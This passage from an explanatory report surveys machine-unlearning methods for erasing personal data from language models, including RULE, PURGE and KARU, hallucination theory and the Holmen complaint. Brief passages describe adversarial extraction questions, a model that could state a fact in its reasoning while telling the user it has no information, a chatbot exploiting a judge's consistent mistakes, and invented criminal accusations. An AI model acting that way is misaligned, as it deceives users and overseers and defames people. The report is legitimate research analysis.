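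DF-MCQ trains the model to be as uncertain as possible when it answers multiple-choice questions about the erased person. The model first writes 20 passages about the person and uses them to generate 300 to 400 questions. Training then moves the probabilities of the answer letters towards equal values, which are 20% each when there are five options. For questions about 100 celebrities, it keeps the probabilities where they were. Nobody has to mark the correct options. Generating the questions took about ten minutes per person, and training took 15 minutes for two people on one graphics processor.

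The researchers tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on people from WPU, two at a time, and compared it with their own implementation of name swapping.

| Test | Original model | Name swapping | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions about the person declined | 0% | 9.2% | 92.7% |
| "Yes" to true statements about the person | 100% | 100% | 77.6% |
| "Yes" to false statements about the person | 48% | 100% | 66% |
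| Correct choice among five, about the person | 74.3% | 36.7% | 18.9% |
| Correct choice among five, on neighbour knowledge | 76.7% | 73.1% | 63.2% |

The name-swapped model said yes to every yes-or-no question about the erased person. If a client asked such a chatbot whether Haldersee had been convicted of fraud, it would say yes. The DF-MCQ model avoided this mainly by declining to answer. But when the researchers added "You must answer Yes or No" to the question, it affirmed about two thirds of the false statements.

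The 9.2% is hard to reconcile with the 84% that Liu, Zhang and colleagues reported. In their comparison, Sun, Manakul and colleagues used the label that Liu, Zhang and colleagues had given to their one-name version. They also describe different training text and used a newer model. Their table therefore doesn't show how well the average over 20 names would have done.

DF-MCQ's figures also need caution. The researchers adjusted the training strength until the model declined to write about the person, so the high refusal rate partly reflects that tuning. The multiple-choice test has the same format as the training. In that format, accuracy on neighbour knowledge fell by more than 13 percentage points, although open answers to neighbour questions didn't get worse.

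It's also unclear whether equal probabilities mean training has removed the fact. Sun, Manakul and colleagues think removing the link between the name and the fact is the easiest way for training to make the letters equally likely. But training might only teach the model to spread its choices evenly whenever this name appears. The researchers accept that there is no sharp boundary between unlearning and obfuscation.

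In 2024 Yuan and colleagues applied the same idea to ordinary text, training a model to give every fragment in its vocabulary the same probability when the text concerned an erased person. On the 20 people from RETURN, their method scored 0.93 for forgetting, compared with 0.82 for "I don't know" with answer preservation. But a model that met the target exactly would output random fragments, which no user would mistake for a normal answer about a stranger. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) evens out the probabilities of only the most likely next fragments, since very unlikely ones have little effect on the output.

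### Forgetting without a target answer

*OPT-OUT* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when researchers don't specify how the model should answer questions about an erased person. Its dataset, ELUDe, covers 20 people whose Wikipedia pages are among the most popular, and 144 neighbours whose pages link to and from theirs. It contains 15,651 questions about the 20 people and 90,954 about the neighbours.

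The researchers train the model to make the recorded answers about the person less likely, while also training it on the answers about neighbours and penalising changes to the weights. The penalty is the Wasserstein distance between the original and new weights, a measure from optimal transport theory. If the weights were a heap of earth, it would be the least work needed to move the earth into its new shape. The researchers can't calculate this exactly for billions of weights, so they estimate it from random one-dimensional projections.

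With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalty raised the score for forgetting from 82.6 to 87.8 and left the score for retained knowledge at 46.6. The original model had scored 45.5 for forgetting and 51.2 for retained knowledge. Retained knowledge fell much more when the researchers trained only on general material, without the neighbours. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their model may produce gibberish about the erased person. They suggest adding "I don't know" training or an automated reply afterwards, so developers would still have to decide what the model should say.

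### Borrowing the model's response to fictitious things

The experiments of 2024 used models with at most eight billion weights, which are now far behind the best chatbots. Most of these experiments trained the model on particular words or probabilities. Some later methods use the model's existing ability to say that it has no information.

LUNAR does this most directly. While a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Shen and colleagues average these separately over the forget set and over 200 questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws, which the model already replies that it can't answer. They then train part of one layer to shift the forget set's activations by the difference between the two averages and to leave the activations for other questions unchanged. In their example, the trained model replies in its own words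 that it can't determine the date of the contract, and mentions both companies. They can also use questions that the model refuses as harmful, which would bring the replies closer to a refusal target.

Gu and colleagues used a similar technique, ReVa, for hazardous biology. They extracted the direction that represents not knowing from 20 questions and steered the unwanted material towards it. With ReVa added to one existing removal method, the model declined 64% of questions when asked once, and nearly all of those again when asked a second time (63% were declined both times). Training took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for "I don't know" training with answer preservation.

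Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) combine removal with a separate refusal step in *Distinguishable Deletion*. They argue that methods which only delete don't specify what the model should output instead, while methods which only refuse leave the knowledge intact. Their training aims to leave the model without a confident continuation for the erased material. For each question, the system computes a score from the strength of all the possible next words and refuses if the score indicates that the model has no answer. To meet the absence target, the system would have to refuse a question about Torvald Essenbeck in the same way, because otherwise the refusal would again single out people who had made a request.

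Shen and colleagues tested LUNAR on invented contracts, invented authors and common knowledge such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, rather than on real people's erasure requests. Au and colleagues also used LUNAR as one of the three training methods in their experiments, in which the outsider found all the erased names. Those models still answered other questions about the same names, so the refusals stood out. Haldersee's partial request would create the same situation. The model's answer about 2009 would have to match its answers about other lawyers' convictions, and its response to a question about an imaginary country is a poor guide to what that answer should be.

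## Reinforcement learning for forgetting a person

RULE, PURGE and KARU, three methods that use reinforcement learning to make a model forget a person, were all tested on the benchmark *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024). *RWKU* covers 200 famous people, such as the novelist Stephen King, chosen by their Wikipedia page views. GPT-4 wrote questions about them, and the researchers kept those that the open model Llama-3-8B could answer.

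The benchmark contains 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 ordinary questions and 6,984 adversarial questions designed to trick the model into revealing what it should have forgotten. An adversarial question might be in French, ask the model to play a historian, or give a fact and ask for the person's name. Another 11,379 questions test neighbour knowledge. For example, a model that has forgotten Stephen King should be unable to name the author of *The Shining* but still able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film.

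Each answer's score is the percentage of the correct answer's words that appear in it in the right order. A low forget score therefore shows only that the correct words are missing. A model that accuses King of an invented crime scores as well as one that says it has no information.

### Three methods without reinforcement learning

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the model's weights to make a text about the person less probable. Because a probability can always get smaller, the training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped reproducing the text, which can eventually ruin its answers to everything else.

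Negative preference optimisation (NPO), from *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), adds a brake. It adapts a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, but keeps only the worse ones, which here are the texts to be forgotten. Training minimises the average of

(2/β) · log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

where p_old is the probability that the original model gives the text, p_new is the current probability, and β is a setting. This quantity can't fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes the method's stability to such a lower bound. At the start the two probabilities are equal, and NPO pushes exactly as hard as gradient ascent. With β at 0.9, the value in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the push falls to about 3% of its initial strength once the text is a hundred times less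 probable than before. As β approaches zero, the brake disappears and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

Rejection tuning is another name for the "I don't know" training used in the previous experiments. The model writes questions about the person, and the engineers replace its answers with "I do not know the answer", then train the model on these question-and-answer pairs in the ordinary way.

Jin and colleagues had no access to the documents that Llama-3-8B had learned from, so they asked the model to write about each person and used that text for training. With gradient ascent, this worked better than using the person's Wikipedia page, because the model forgot about as much but had a higher neighbour score (79.0 versus 68.1).

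Rejection tuning cut the score on ordinary questions from 76.4 to 13.4, but the score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. The model had learned to decline questions, and these sentences aren't phrased as questions. Models trained with gradient ascent or NPO tended to give a wrong answer instead of declining.

### RULE: rewarding refusals

In all three methods, engineers supply the text that the model trains on, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes the answers and engineers supply a formula that computes a reward for each one. *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) mostly used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. Training makes the words of answers with above-average rewards more probable and the words of below-average ones less probable, while a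 penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy.

Reinforcement learning only works here if the sampled answers differ in reward. A model that can answer questions about Stephen King almost never refuses them, so at first there are almost no refusals to reinforce. RULE therefore starts with a short round of rejection tuning, in which every refusal contains the person's name, such as "I don't know the answer about Stephen King". Without this stage, the forget score fell only from 76.9 to 71.4. Telling the model in its prompt to forget the person partly made up for skipping the stage, lowering the score to 44.2.

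After this stage the model refuses too much, including questions about other people. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each question about King as a look-alike question about someone else, such as J.K. Rowling. The reward has one rule for each kind of question, and a bracket counts as 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't:

Question about the erased person: ½ [contains a refusal phrase] + ½ [contains the person's name]

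Look-alike question: ½ [contains no refusal phrase] + ½ [is close to the original model's answer]

A program looks for refusals by matching text against a long list of patterns, such as "not sure" or "no information". Its verdicts agreed with human ones in over 95% of a sample.

With GRPO, RULE cut Llama-3-8B's forget score from 76.9 to 27.7, while the neighbour score fell from 87.6 to 73.7. The first stage alone had reached 57.1 and 77.4, so reinforcement learning produced most of the drop in the forget score and lowered the neighbour score by only another 3.7 points. Training took about half an hour per person on four A100 GPUs.

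The look-alike questions were essential. When the researchers replaced them with questions about another, unrelated person from the benchmark, the forget score fell further, to 19.9, but the neighbour score collapsed to 23.6 because the model had started refusing nearly everything. A company that wants to remove Haldersee's conviction would have to choose its look-alikes just as carefully, asking about other lawyers in Lünsand and their court records rather than about novelists.

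RULE trains the model to refuse questions about the erased person rather than to respond as if it had no information about them. Half the reward for such a question depends on naming the person, so a stranger can tell from the model's refusals whose data the company has removed. The researchers also had a model grade the answers for readability, helpfulness and truthfulness, and RULE averaged 89.1, compared with 72.8 for the best NPO variant. But under the grading instructions, "I'm not allowed to answer questions about Stephen King" gets five out of five for helpfulness and "I don't know" gets one, so much of RULE's lead in this test comes from refusing by name.

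Naming the person may also have hurt its score on adversarial questions, which was 38.3, compared with 16.8 on ordinary questions. Some adversarial questions describe the person and ask who it is, so a model that replies "I can't discuss Stephen King" gives away the answer.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues also offer a theorem to show that their method makes fewer mistakes about what to refuse than supervised training does. The theorem compares only upper limits on the two error rates, and it assumes the worst case for supervised training, in which the model is trained without examples about other people and refuses every question about them. Engineers who train on refusals normally include such examples, so the theorem gives them little help in choosing between the two methods.

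### PURGE: a list of forbidden terms

*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) uses a simpler reward in its method, PURGE. For each person, the model answers a set of questions, GPT-4 extracts from the answers the names and concepts that describe the person, and a human checks the list and keeps the 50 most revealing terms. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it contains none of these terms and 0 otherwise. PURGE has no look-alike questions, so only the penalty for moving away from the original model protects the model's information about other people.

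GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes that answer up or down:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

Suppose the model produces four answers to "Was Corvin Haldersee convicted in 2009?" and the list of terms includes "drink-driving" and his name. (A later study by the same group includes the person's name in its lists.) Two answers get a reward of 1 and two get 0, so the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The table shows what RULE's formula would give for the same four answers.

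| Sampled answer | RULE reward | RULE advantage | PURGE reward | PURGE advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Corvin Haldersee paid a fine for drink-driving, but I'm not sure how much." | 1 | +0.90 | 0 | −1 |
| "I don't know anything about Corvin Haldersee." | 1 | +0.90 | 0 | −1 |
| "I have no information about that." | 0.5 | −0.30 | 1 | +1 |
| "Yes, he was." | 0 | −1.51 | 1 | +1 |

Haldersee should want the third answer, but RULE would make it less likely because it leaves out his name. RULE would also make the first answer more likely, even though it reveals the offence, because the program checks only for "not sure" and his name, and that answer contains both. The first stage of training probably makes such half-refusals rare, but the formula wouldn't correct any that occur.

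PURGE gets the first and third answers right but rewards "Yes, he was" as much as "I have no information about that". "Yes, for embezzlement" would earn the same reward, because the embezzlement claim is false and the list contains only true facts. An operator could catch the bare "yes" by having a second model judge each answer. PURGE avoids using a judge model so that anyone can check the reward with a text search.

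If all four answers contain a forbidden term, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. If only one answer contains no forbidden term, its advantage is +1.73 and the other three have advantages of −0.58 each.

In experiments with Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights, PURGE caused little forgetting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score on ordinary questions about the person fell from .523 to .422, while NPO lowered it to .257. PURGE did less damage to neighbour knowledge, where the score fell from .538 to .525, compared with .457 for NPO. It also needed only about one twenty-second of the 298,067 tokens of text about each person that NPO used. That is an advantage if storing material about the person is itself a problem, but the forgetting is too weak for an erasure request.

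The mathematical guarantees don't help much either. One theorem limits how often the model will still output forbidden terms after endless training. In the version used to explain the results, this limit is the original model's rate, so the theorem guarantees only that training won't make things worse. A second theorem limits the loss of usefulness to about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the actual losses on the general tests were at most 0.036.

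The researchers also applied PURGE to three Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. The larger the model, the more information it still revealed afterwards. They conclude that larger models are harder to unlearn, although the larger models probably also contained more of the information to begin with.

### Rewards that count and weigh

A binary reward can't distinguish an answer with one forbidden term from an answer with ten. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested two alternatives in July 2026. The first counts the forbidden terms in an answer, m, and gives a reward of

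exp(−m / τ)

where τ controls how fast the reward shrinks. At τ = 0.5, which worked best, no terms earn 1, one term earns 0.135 and two earn 0.018. Four answers with one, two, three and five forbidden terms would all have an advantage of zero under PURGE. Here the first gets +1.72 and the other three get negative values, so the model can learn from a group in which every answer fails.

The second alternative uses PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original ranking of web pages. It links forbidden terms with similar meanings into a network and gives more weight to terms that are well connected to the person's name. An answer's reward is 1 minus the sum of the weights of the forbidden terms it contains, with a minimum of 0. For example, an answer containing two terms with weights of 0.9 would get a reward of 0, and one containing two terms with weights of 0.1 would get 0.8.

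| Reward | Questions about the person | Adversarial questions | Neighbour questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | .539 | .629 | .537 |
| Binary (PURGE) | .365 | .408 | .504 |
| Counting terms | .382 | .417 | .495 |
| Weighing terms | .350 | .390 | .498 |

The scores in the table are averages over 20 people after 1,500 training steps with Phi-3-mini. The abstract reports that both new rewards consistently beat the binary one, but the counting reward's final scores were slightly worse than the binary reward's on all three measures. The weighing reward was slightly better on the person and slightly worse on neighbours. All these gaps are small compared with the standard deviations across people, which ranged from .14 to .27.

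The clear gain from the weighing reward is speed. It achieved as much forgetting after 500 steps as the binary reward did after 1,500, which would matter to a company that has to remove information about many people.

PURGE also did better here than in its original paper, cutting the score on ordinary questions by .174 instead of .101. The researchers used the original settings, so the difference may come from the choice of people or the length of training. Either way, the first paper's figures may understate how well a plain list of terms works.

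A request like Haldersee's would need different weights. Terms close to his name would include "lawyer" and "tenancy", which he is happy for the chatbot to mention, while the drink-driving fine might count as marginal. An engineer could set the weights by hand, giving the fine a high weight and Haldersee's profession none.

### KARU: rewarding single words

In the sentence "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", only the last word reveals the fact. RULE gives the whole sentence one reward, so training also changes the probabilities of "first", "published" and "novel". Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Should LLMs Forget* that words carrying facts made up less than 10% of the model's answers on RWKU. Their method, KARU, published in October 2026, rewards individual tokens.

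They start from an ideal that nobody can compute. If engineers had a copy of the model retrained without the person, they could train the current model to match it by giving each token the reward

log(p_retrained / p_current)

If the current model gave "Carrie" a probability of 0.68 and the retrained one gave it 0.01, the reward would be about −4.2. Since the retrained model doesn't exist, KARU uses only the sign. In an answer about the erased person, a token that carries a fact gets −1, a token in a refusal phrase gets +1, and every other token gets 0. The signs are reversed for questions about other people.

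The ideal justifies only the −1, because a retrained model might well make up an answer instead of refusing, as the stand-in trained without some of TOFU's invented authors usually did. The researchers added the preference for refusals because earlier work had it. KARU also starts from RULE's first stage and counts the person's name as part of the refusal when it occurs in a refusal phrase, so it shares RULE's main drawback for erasure requests.

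KARU's second component brings the model's predictions closer to what they would be if it had never learned the fact. A token reward can make "Carrie" less likely but make some other title just as likely as "Carrie" was. To prevent this, KARU also raises the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions wherever a fact would appear. The researchers measured the entropy of the model's predictions on 50 questions and answers about invented facts, written by GPT-5.5, and 50 about real facts. It averaged 3.96 for the invented facts and 1.42 for the real ones, roughly the difference between choosing among 52 equally likely words and choosing among four.

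The invented facts served only to justify the approach, and KARU doesn't train on them. Its formula keeps rewarding higher entropy even above 3.96, so engineers have to limit the effect with the strength setting. The researchers found that setting it too high damages neighbour knowledge. Using 3.96 as a target would be an improvement, because a model that is far less certain about Haldersee than about an invented lawyer is also behaving unusually.

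The third component protects retained questions that are close to the forget set in the model's internal representations. The researchers found that performance fell most on the closest questions, so KARU samples those more often during training.

The table adds the components one at a time to RULE with GRPO, using Llama-3-8B.

| Version | Forget score | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| RULE | 32.5 | 71.9 |
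| With token rewards | 25.6 | 70.4 |
| With higher entropy as well | 22.1 | 65.3 |
| With more questions about close neighbours as well | 22.6 | 71.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from the token rewards. Raising the entropy improved forgetting by another 3.5 points but lowered neighbour knowledge by five points. The extra questions about close neighbours more than made up for that loss.

KARU finds the fact-carrying words with a program that recognises names, followed by some automatic corrections. This suits questions about King's novels and birthplace better than it suits Haldersee's case, because "drink-driving" isn't a name and the program could easily overlook it. His request includes the words that matter, so an engineer could add them to the list directly.

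### Comparing the methods

Three of the papers report results for Llama-3-8B. Each cell of the table gives the forget score, which should be low, then the neighbour score, which should be high. For rejection tuning, the middle column gives the first stage of RULE, which uses fewer questions.

| Method | Jin and colleagues | Zhang, Jin and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 / 90.7 | 76.9 / 87.6 | 76.9 / 87.6 |
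| Instruction in the prompt | 12.8 / 55.7 | | |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 / 79.0 | 68.4 / 79.8 | 68.4 / 79.8 |
| Rejection tuning | 33.1 / 67.4 | 57.1 / 77.4 | 58.7 / 77.9 |
| NPO | 26.2 / 72.6 | 40.3 / 75.1 | 31.5 / 72.1 |
| RULE with GRPO | | 27.7 / 73.7 | 32.5 / 71.9 |
| KARU with GRPO | | | 22.6 / 71.1 |

In the RULE paper, reinforcement learning scores 27.7 and NPO 40.3, where lower is better. When Xu and colleagues ran both again, plain NPO scored 31.5 and RULE 32.5, with almost the same neighbour scores. In the benchmark's own paper, NPO scored 26.2. The papers don't all use the same selection of people, so these scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, NPO's score varies by 14 points across the papers, which is more than the 12.6-point lead RULE originally reported over it. How carefully a team sets up NPO seems to matter about as much as whether it uses reinforcement learning.

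KARU's lead of about nine points over NPO is more convincing, since the same team ran both and the neighbour scores are close. But it comes entirely from ordinary questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences. On adversarial questions KARU scored 34.0 and NPO 33.0, so someone determined to find out about an erased person would do about equally well against either.

The ranking also changes with the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, RULE forgot less than NPO (43.5 against 39.7, where lower is better) but kept more neighbour knowledge (49.6 against 41.8). KARU had the best forget score on both models, with 29.0 on Qwen2.5-7B and 27.0 on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. On the smaller model it also had the lowest neighbour score of all the methods, 49.5, so part of its forgetting there probably came from heavier damage to the model.

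Instructing the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person requires no training and gave the lowest forget score in the table, 12.8, but it also did the most harm to neighbour knowledge. Its effectiveness depends heavily on how well the model follows instructions. In Jin and colleagues' test, the instruction only lowered Phi-3-mini's forget score from 51.8 to 36.0, and in the PURGE experiments a similar instruction left the score on ordinary questions almost unchanged.

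### Whether the model becomes less useful

Binns and Edwards warned in 2024, before RULE and its successors appeared, that training a model to avoid specific people would "seriously hamper utility".

The broad version of this objection looks wrong when people are erased one at a time. After RULE, Llama-3-8B's score on a reasoning test went from 41.0 to 41.7, and its score on the general knowledge quiz TriviaQA went from 53.7 to 54.8. After KARU, its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, went from 63.3 to 63.0. A user who never asks about the erased person, or anything connected with them, would probably not notice a difference.

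RULE and KARU both lower the model's neighbour score by between a sixth and a fifth, which users would notice when they ask about people and things connected to the forgotten person. For King, that affects questions about films, co-authors and other novelists, but users can find those answers elsewhere. For Haldersee, it might affect questions about his business partners, the lawyers he has faced in court, and the three other defendants in the newspaper's round-up. None of these people made an erasure request, and a chatbot that gives worse answers about a lawyer because a colleague wanted to be forgotten harms that lawyer a little.

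The damage can also be much greater, most clearly in RULE's neighbour score of 23.6 with the wrong comparison questions. The choice of algorithm can matter too. With PPO, an older algorithm, RULE's neighbour score was 73.9 in its own paper but only 61.4 when Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment. On MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting books or news articles, RULE with PPO reduced the score for material the model should have kept from 71.0 to 13.6. RULE with GRPO scored 55.6, and KARU scored 60.0.

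The objection therefore applies to careless training and, in a local form, to careful training. It may also apply when a model has to forget thousands of people, but none of these figures cover that case.

### From celebrities to a local lawyer

RWKU's subjects are among the most famous people in the world. Binns and Edwards expect obscure people to be easier to forget, because fewer documents mention them. A model that processed one report about Haldersee a few times has probably learned about his conviction less firmly than the title of King's first novel. If so, gentler training might be enough, and might do less damage.

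But these methods rely on the model to produce the training material. Jin and colleagues had it write about each person, and PURGE builds its list of forbidden terms from the model's answers. If asked to write about Haldersee, the model might produce one true sentence and a page of false ones. A list based on that page would mostly forbid false statements and could miss the true one. The company would instead have to work from the request, which contains the facts, and delete its working material after training.

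None of the three rewards aims at absence, but an engineer could write one that does. For questions about Haldersee's conviction it might be:

½ [makes no claim about whether he was convicted] + ½ [a judge can't tell the answer from answers about other lawyers]

A second model would act as the judge and compare the answer, with the name masked, to the chatbot's replies about real lawyers for whom it has no report of a conviction. A refusal by name would lose the second half of the reward because it would stand out from those replies. "Yes, he was", "Yes, for embezzlement" and "No, never" would all lose the first half. The look-alike questions would cover Haldersee's tenancy work, the convictions of other lawyers that the model should still report, and the tenor who shares his name. RULE, PURGE and KARU didn't test a reward like this. It would take more compute than a text search, and the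 chatbot would learn to exploit any mistake that the judge made consistently.

The largest model here has only eight billion weights, as in the 2024 experiments. None is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci call a test on reasoning models a critical next step, because many existing unlearning methods get substantially worse when a model reasons explicitly. PURGE's reward does at least cover everything the model writes. If it covered only the final answer, the model could discuss the 2009 conviction in its reasoning and then reply that it has no information, and some chatbots let users read that reasoning.

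## Personal details the model makes up

RULE, PURGE and KARU are meant to remove true facts that a model learned from its training text. But the chatbot made up the claim that Ilse Varnholt, the physiotherapist, was fined for billing fraud, so the company has no document to delete and no stored fact to unlearn. If the company deletes everything it does hold about her, the model will have even less information to draw on the next time someone types her name.

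### Why deletion doesn't help

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn.

Their explanation starts with the base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't yet been trained further to act as an assistant. A base model learns to spell because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name because no pattern connects the two.

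Suppose the training text contains ten statements of somebody's birthday. Five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, one gives Varnholt's and one gives Corvin Haldersee's. Two of the ten, or 20%, are about a person who appears only once. Alan Turing devised an estimate that puts the chance of the next statement being about someone new at roughly the same 20%. If users ask about people as often as the text mentions them, about one question in five will be about a birthday that wasn't in the training text. The model has still learned that a date follows "was born on", so it writes one, and the date is almost certainly wrong.

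Ten statements are too few for a guarantee. For N statements, the researchers prove that the share of wrong answers will, with at least 99% probability, be no lower than

s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of statements that appear once, w is the number of possible wrong answers, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. If 20% of 100 million statements appear once, the lower bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or 0.18 − δ.

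In a base model, δ is usually small because training pushes the model to match its training text. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors but would have a large δ. A finished chatbot can therefore avoid making up details, but only if later training moves it away from imitating text.

The theorem also shows why deletion can backfire. If the company deletes the only statement of Varnholt's birthday from the training data, she becomes one of the people whose birthdays never appear there. The model can then answer correctly only by luck, but it is still likely to give a date.

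Everyone has a birthday, but most people have never been fined for fraud, so a model that followed the statistics would guess that Varnholt hasn't either. The wording of the question may have led the model to invent the fine. Text that introduces a private person by their full name is often a court report, which could make an offence a likely continuation. This is only a guess, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

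### Grading that rewards guesses

Developers could train the finished chatbot to admit when it has no information. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. They looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

If a model's best guess at Varnholt's birth month has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average under this kind of marking, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A developer who wants a high score will therefore end up with a model that guesses.

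The researchers propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. A guess with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points on average.

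### Signals for known and unknown names

Models carry some internal information about whether a name is familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) examined Google's open Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Some components were active almost only for names the model could recall facts about, and others almost only for names it couldn't.

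These components affect the answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* reports that strengthening the "known" signal during a question about a made-up athlete made the model more likely to invent facts about him. The researchers also made the model refuse questions about people it had information on.

Researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and a signal for a known name switches that default off. The researchers suspect that many hallucinations happen when this mechanism goes wrong. A name could switch the default off if the model has processed it often enough to recognise it but has learned almost nothing about the person.

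This is a problem for partial erasure. Haldersee wants the chatbot to keep describing his tenancy practice, so his name has to stay familiar to the model. If training removes only the 2009 conviction, a question about his criminal record will still activate the "known" signal, but the model will have no fact to give. The mechanism suggests it would be more likely to make up an answer than if it had never processed his name.

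### Invention after unlearning

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes something very similar. The method changes the model's activations, not its weights, when a question concerns one of the TOFU authors to be forgotten. This steers the model away from the memorised answer but leaves the author's name and the type of fact in place, so the model gives a plausible wrong answer. This didn't always work. In one example, the largest model, with eight billion weights, still correctly gave the jobs of an author's parents as florist and game developer, while two smaller models gave wrong ones.

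*Position* (2026) argues that removing evidence can be expected to cause such inventions, so they are not a failure of unlearning. It judges unlearning by whether the model behaves like one retrained without the data. That is a defensible definition of removing data, but the absence target requires more.

Few unlearning experiments directly count the details a model makes up about the erased person. Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured only how often their model said the information was unavailable, so the remaining answers could be either leaked or made up. RULE's score for answer quality is even less informative here, because truthfulness is only one part of it.

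*Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to make models forget faces, defines hallucination more narrowly. It counts an answer as a hallucination only if it confidently gives exactly one name and that name is wrong, so "It might be A or B" doesn't count. That seems reasonable for naming a face but too lenient for crimes, since "either fraud or embezzlement" would harm Varnholt about as much as a single accusation.

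Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested which questions lead models to make things up, using four models and questions about Harry Potter and US senators who served between 2000 and 2010. They scored each question by how many well-connected people and things it mentioned. Questions with high scores were the least likely to produce a hallucination before unlearning, but the most likely to after unlearning by gradient ascent with a safeguard for other material. The researchers think that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so the training damages those weights repeatedly.

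They conclude that the questions a model is most likely to stop answering correctly are also the most likely to get a "confident, fabricated" answer. Their categories don't fully support this, because "hallucination" included incoherent text and answers unrelated to the subject, while plausible but incorrect statements had a separate category. The effect may also be weak for Haldersee, who has far fewer connections in the training text than a senator has.

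Unlearning can also make a model invent more about other subjects. In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) made two models forget famous people from the RWKU benchmark and then ran HaluEval, a general test of hallucination. The table shows the share of the test each model passed without hallucinating.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
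|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 81.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 65.7% | 77.2% |
| NPO | 66.2% | 79.5% |
| "I don't know" answers | 85.1% | 76.4% |
| Preferring refusals to true answers | 91.8% | 71.5% |
| Preferring false answers to true ones | 44.9% | 33.5% |
| Passages of false facts | 38.2% | 70.6% |
| Plausible alternative answers | 45.4% | 56.6% |

The last three methods replace the truth about a person with fiction, and the models then also made up more about unrelated subjects. The refusal methods' high scores on Llama-3-8B are probably inflated. Ye and colleagues suspect that the model was refusing too many questions, which the test happened to reward. On Mistral-7B, the passages of false facts did hardly more harm than the preference for refusals.

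The false facts often contradicted each other. One passage might have Stephen King born in Beijing and another in Tokyo. When the researchers made all the passages about a person consistent, the model forgot more of the true facts (its score on the forget set fell from 0.488 to 0.376) and kept almost as much other knowledge as before.

These results give a company good reason not to train its model on a harmless made-up life for Varnholt in which she has never been involved in a court case. They are a weaker reason to avoid the made-up biographies that Liu, Zhang and colleagues used, because those researchers trained the model toward averaged predictions, not toward the false facts themselves.

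### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian with three sons and no public role. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it generated a false story that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that he was serving 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder the third.

noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025. Some details in the story were right. Trondheim is his home town, he has three sons, and the age gap between the two boys it described was close to a real one. The model could have guessed Trondheim, since it is one of Norway's largest cities. It is less likely to have guessed the number of sons, so it may have learned a little about him and invented the rest. That would fit the account of half-familiar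 names, but only OpenAI could check whether it is true.

Holmen first complained to OpenAI and got a standard reply. noyb then asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that its answers about Holmen are accurate, to temporarily restrict the processing of his data, and to impose a fine. noyb relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and controllers to take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. It treats OpenAI's warning to users that output may be inaccurate as an admission that the model can't comply.

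OpenAI told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that the same question later produced a neutral answer, which mentioned business owners called Arve Holmen with a caveat that they might not be the same person.

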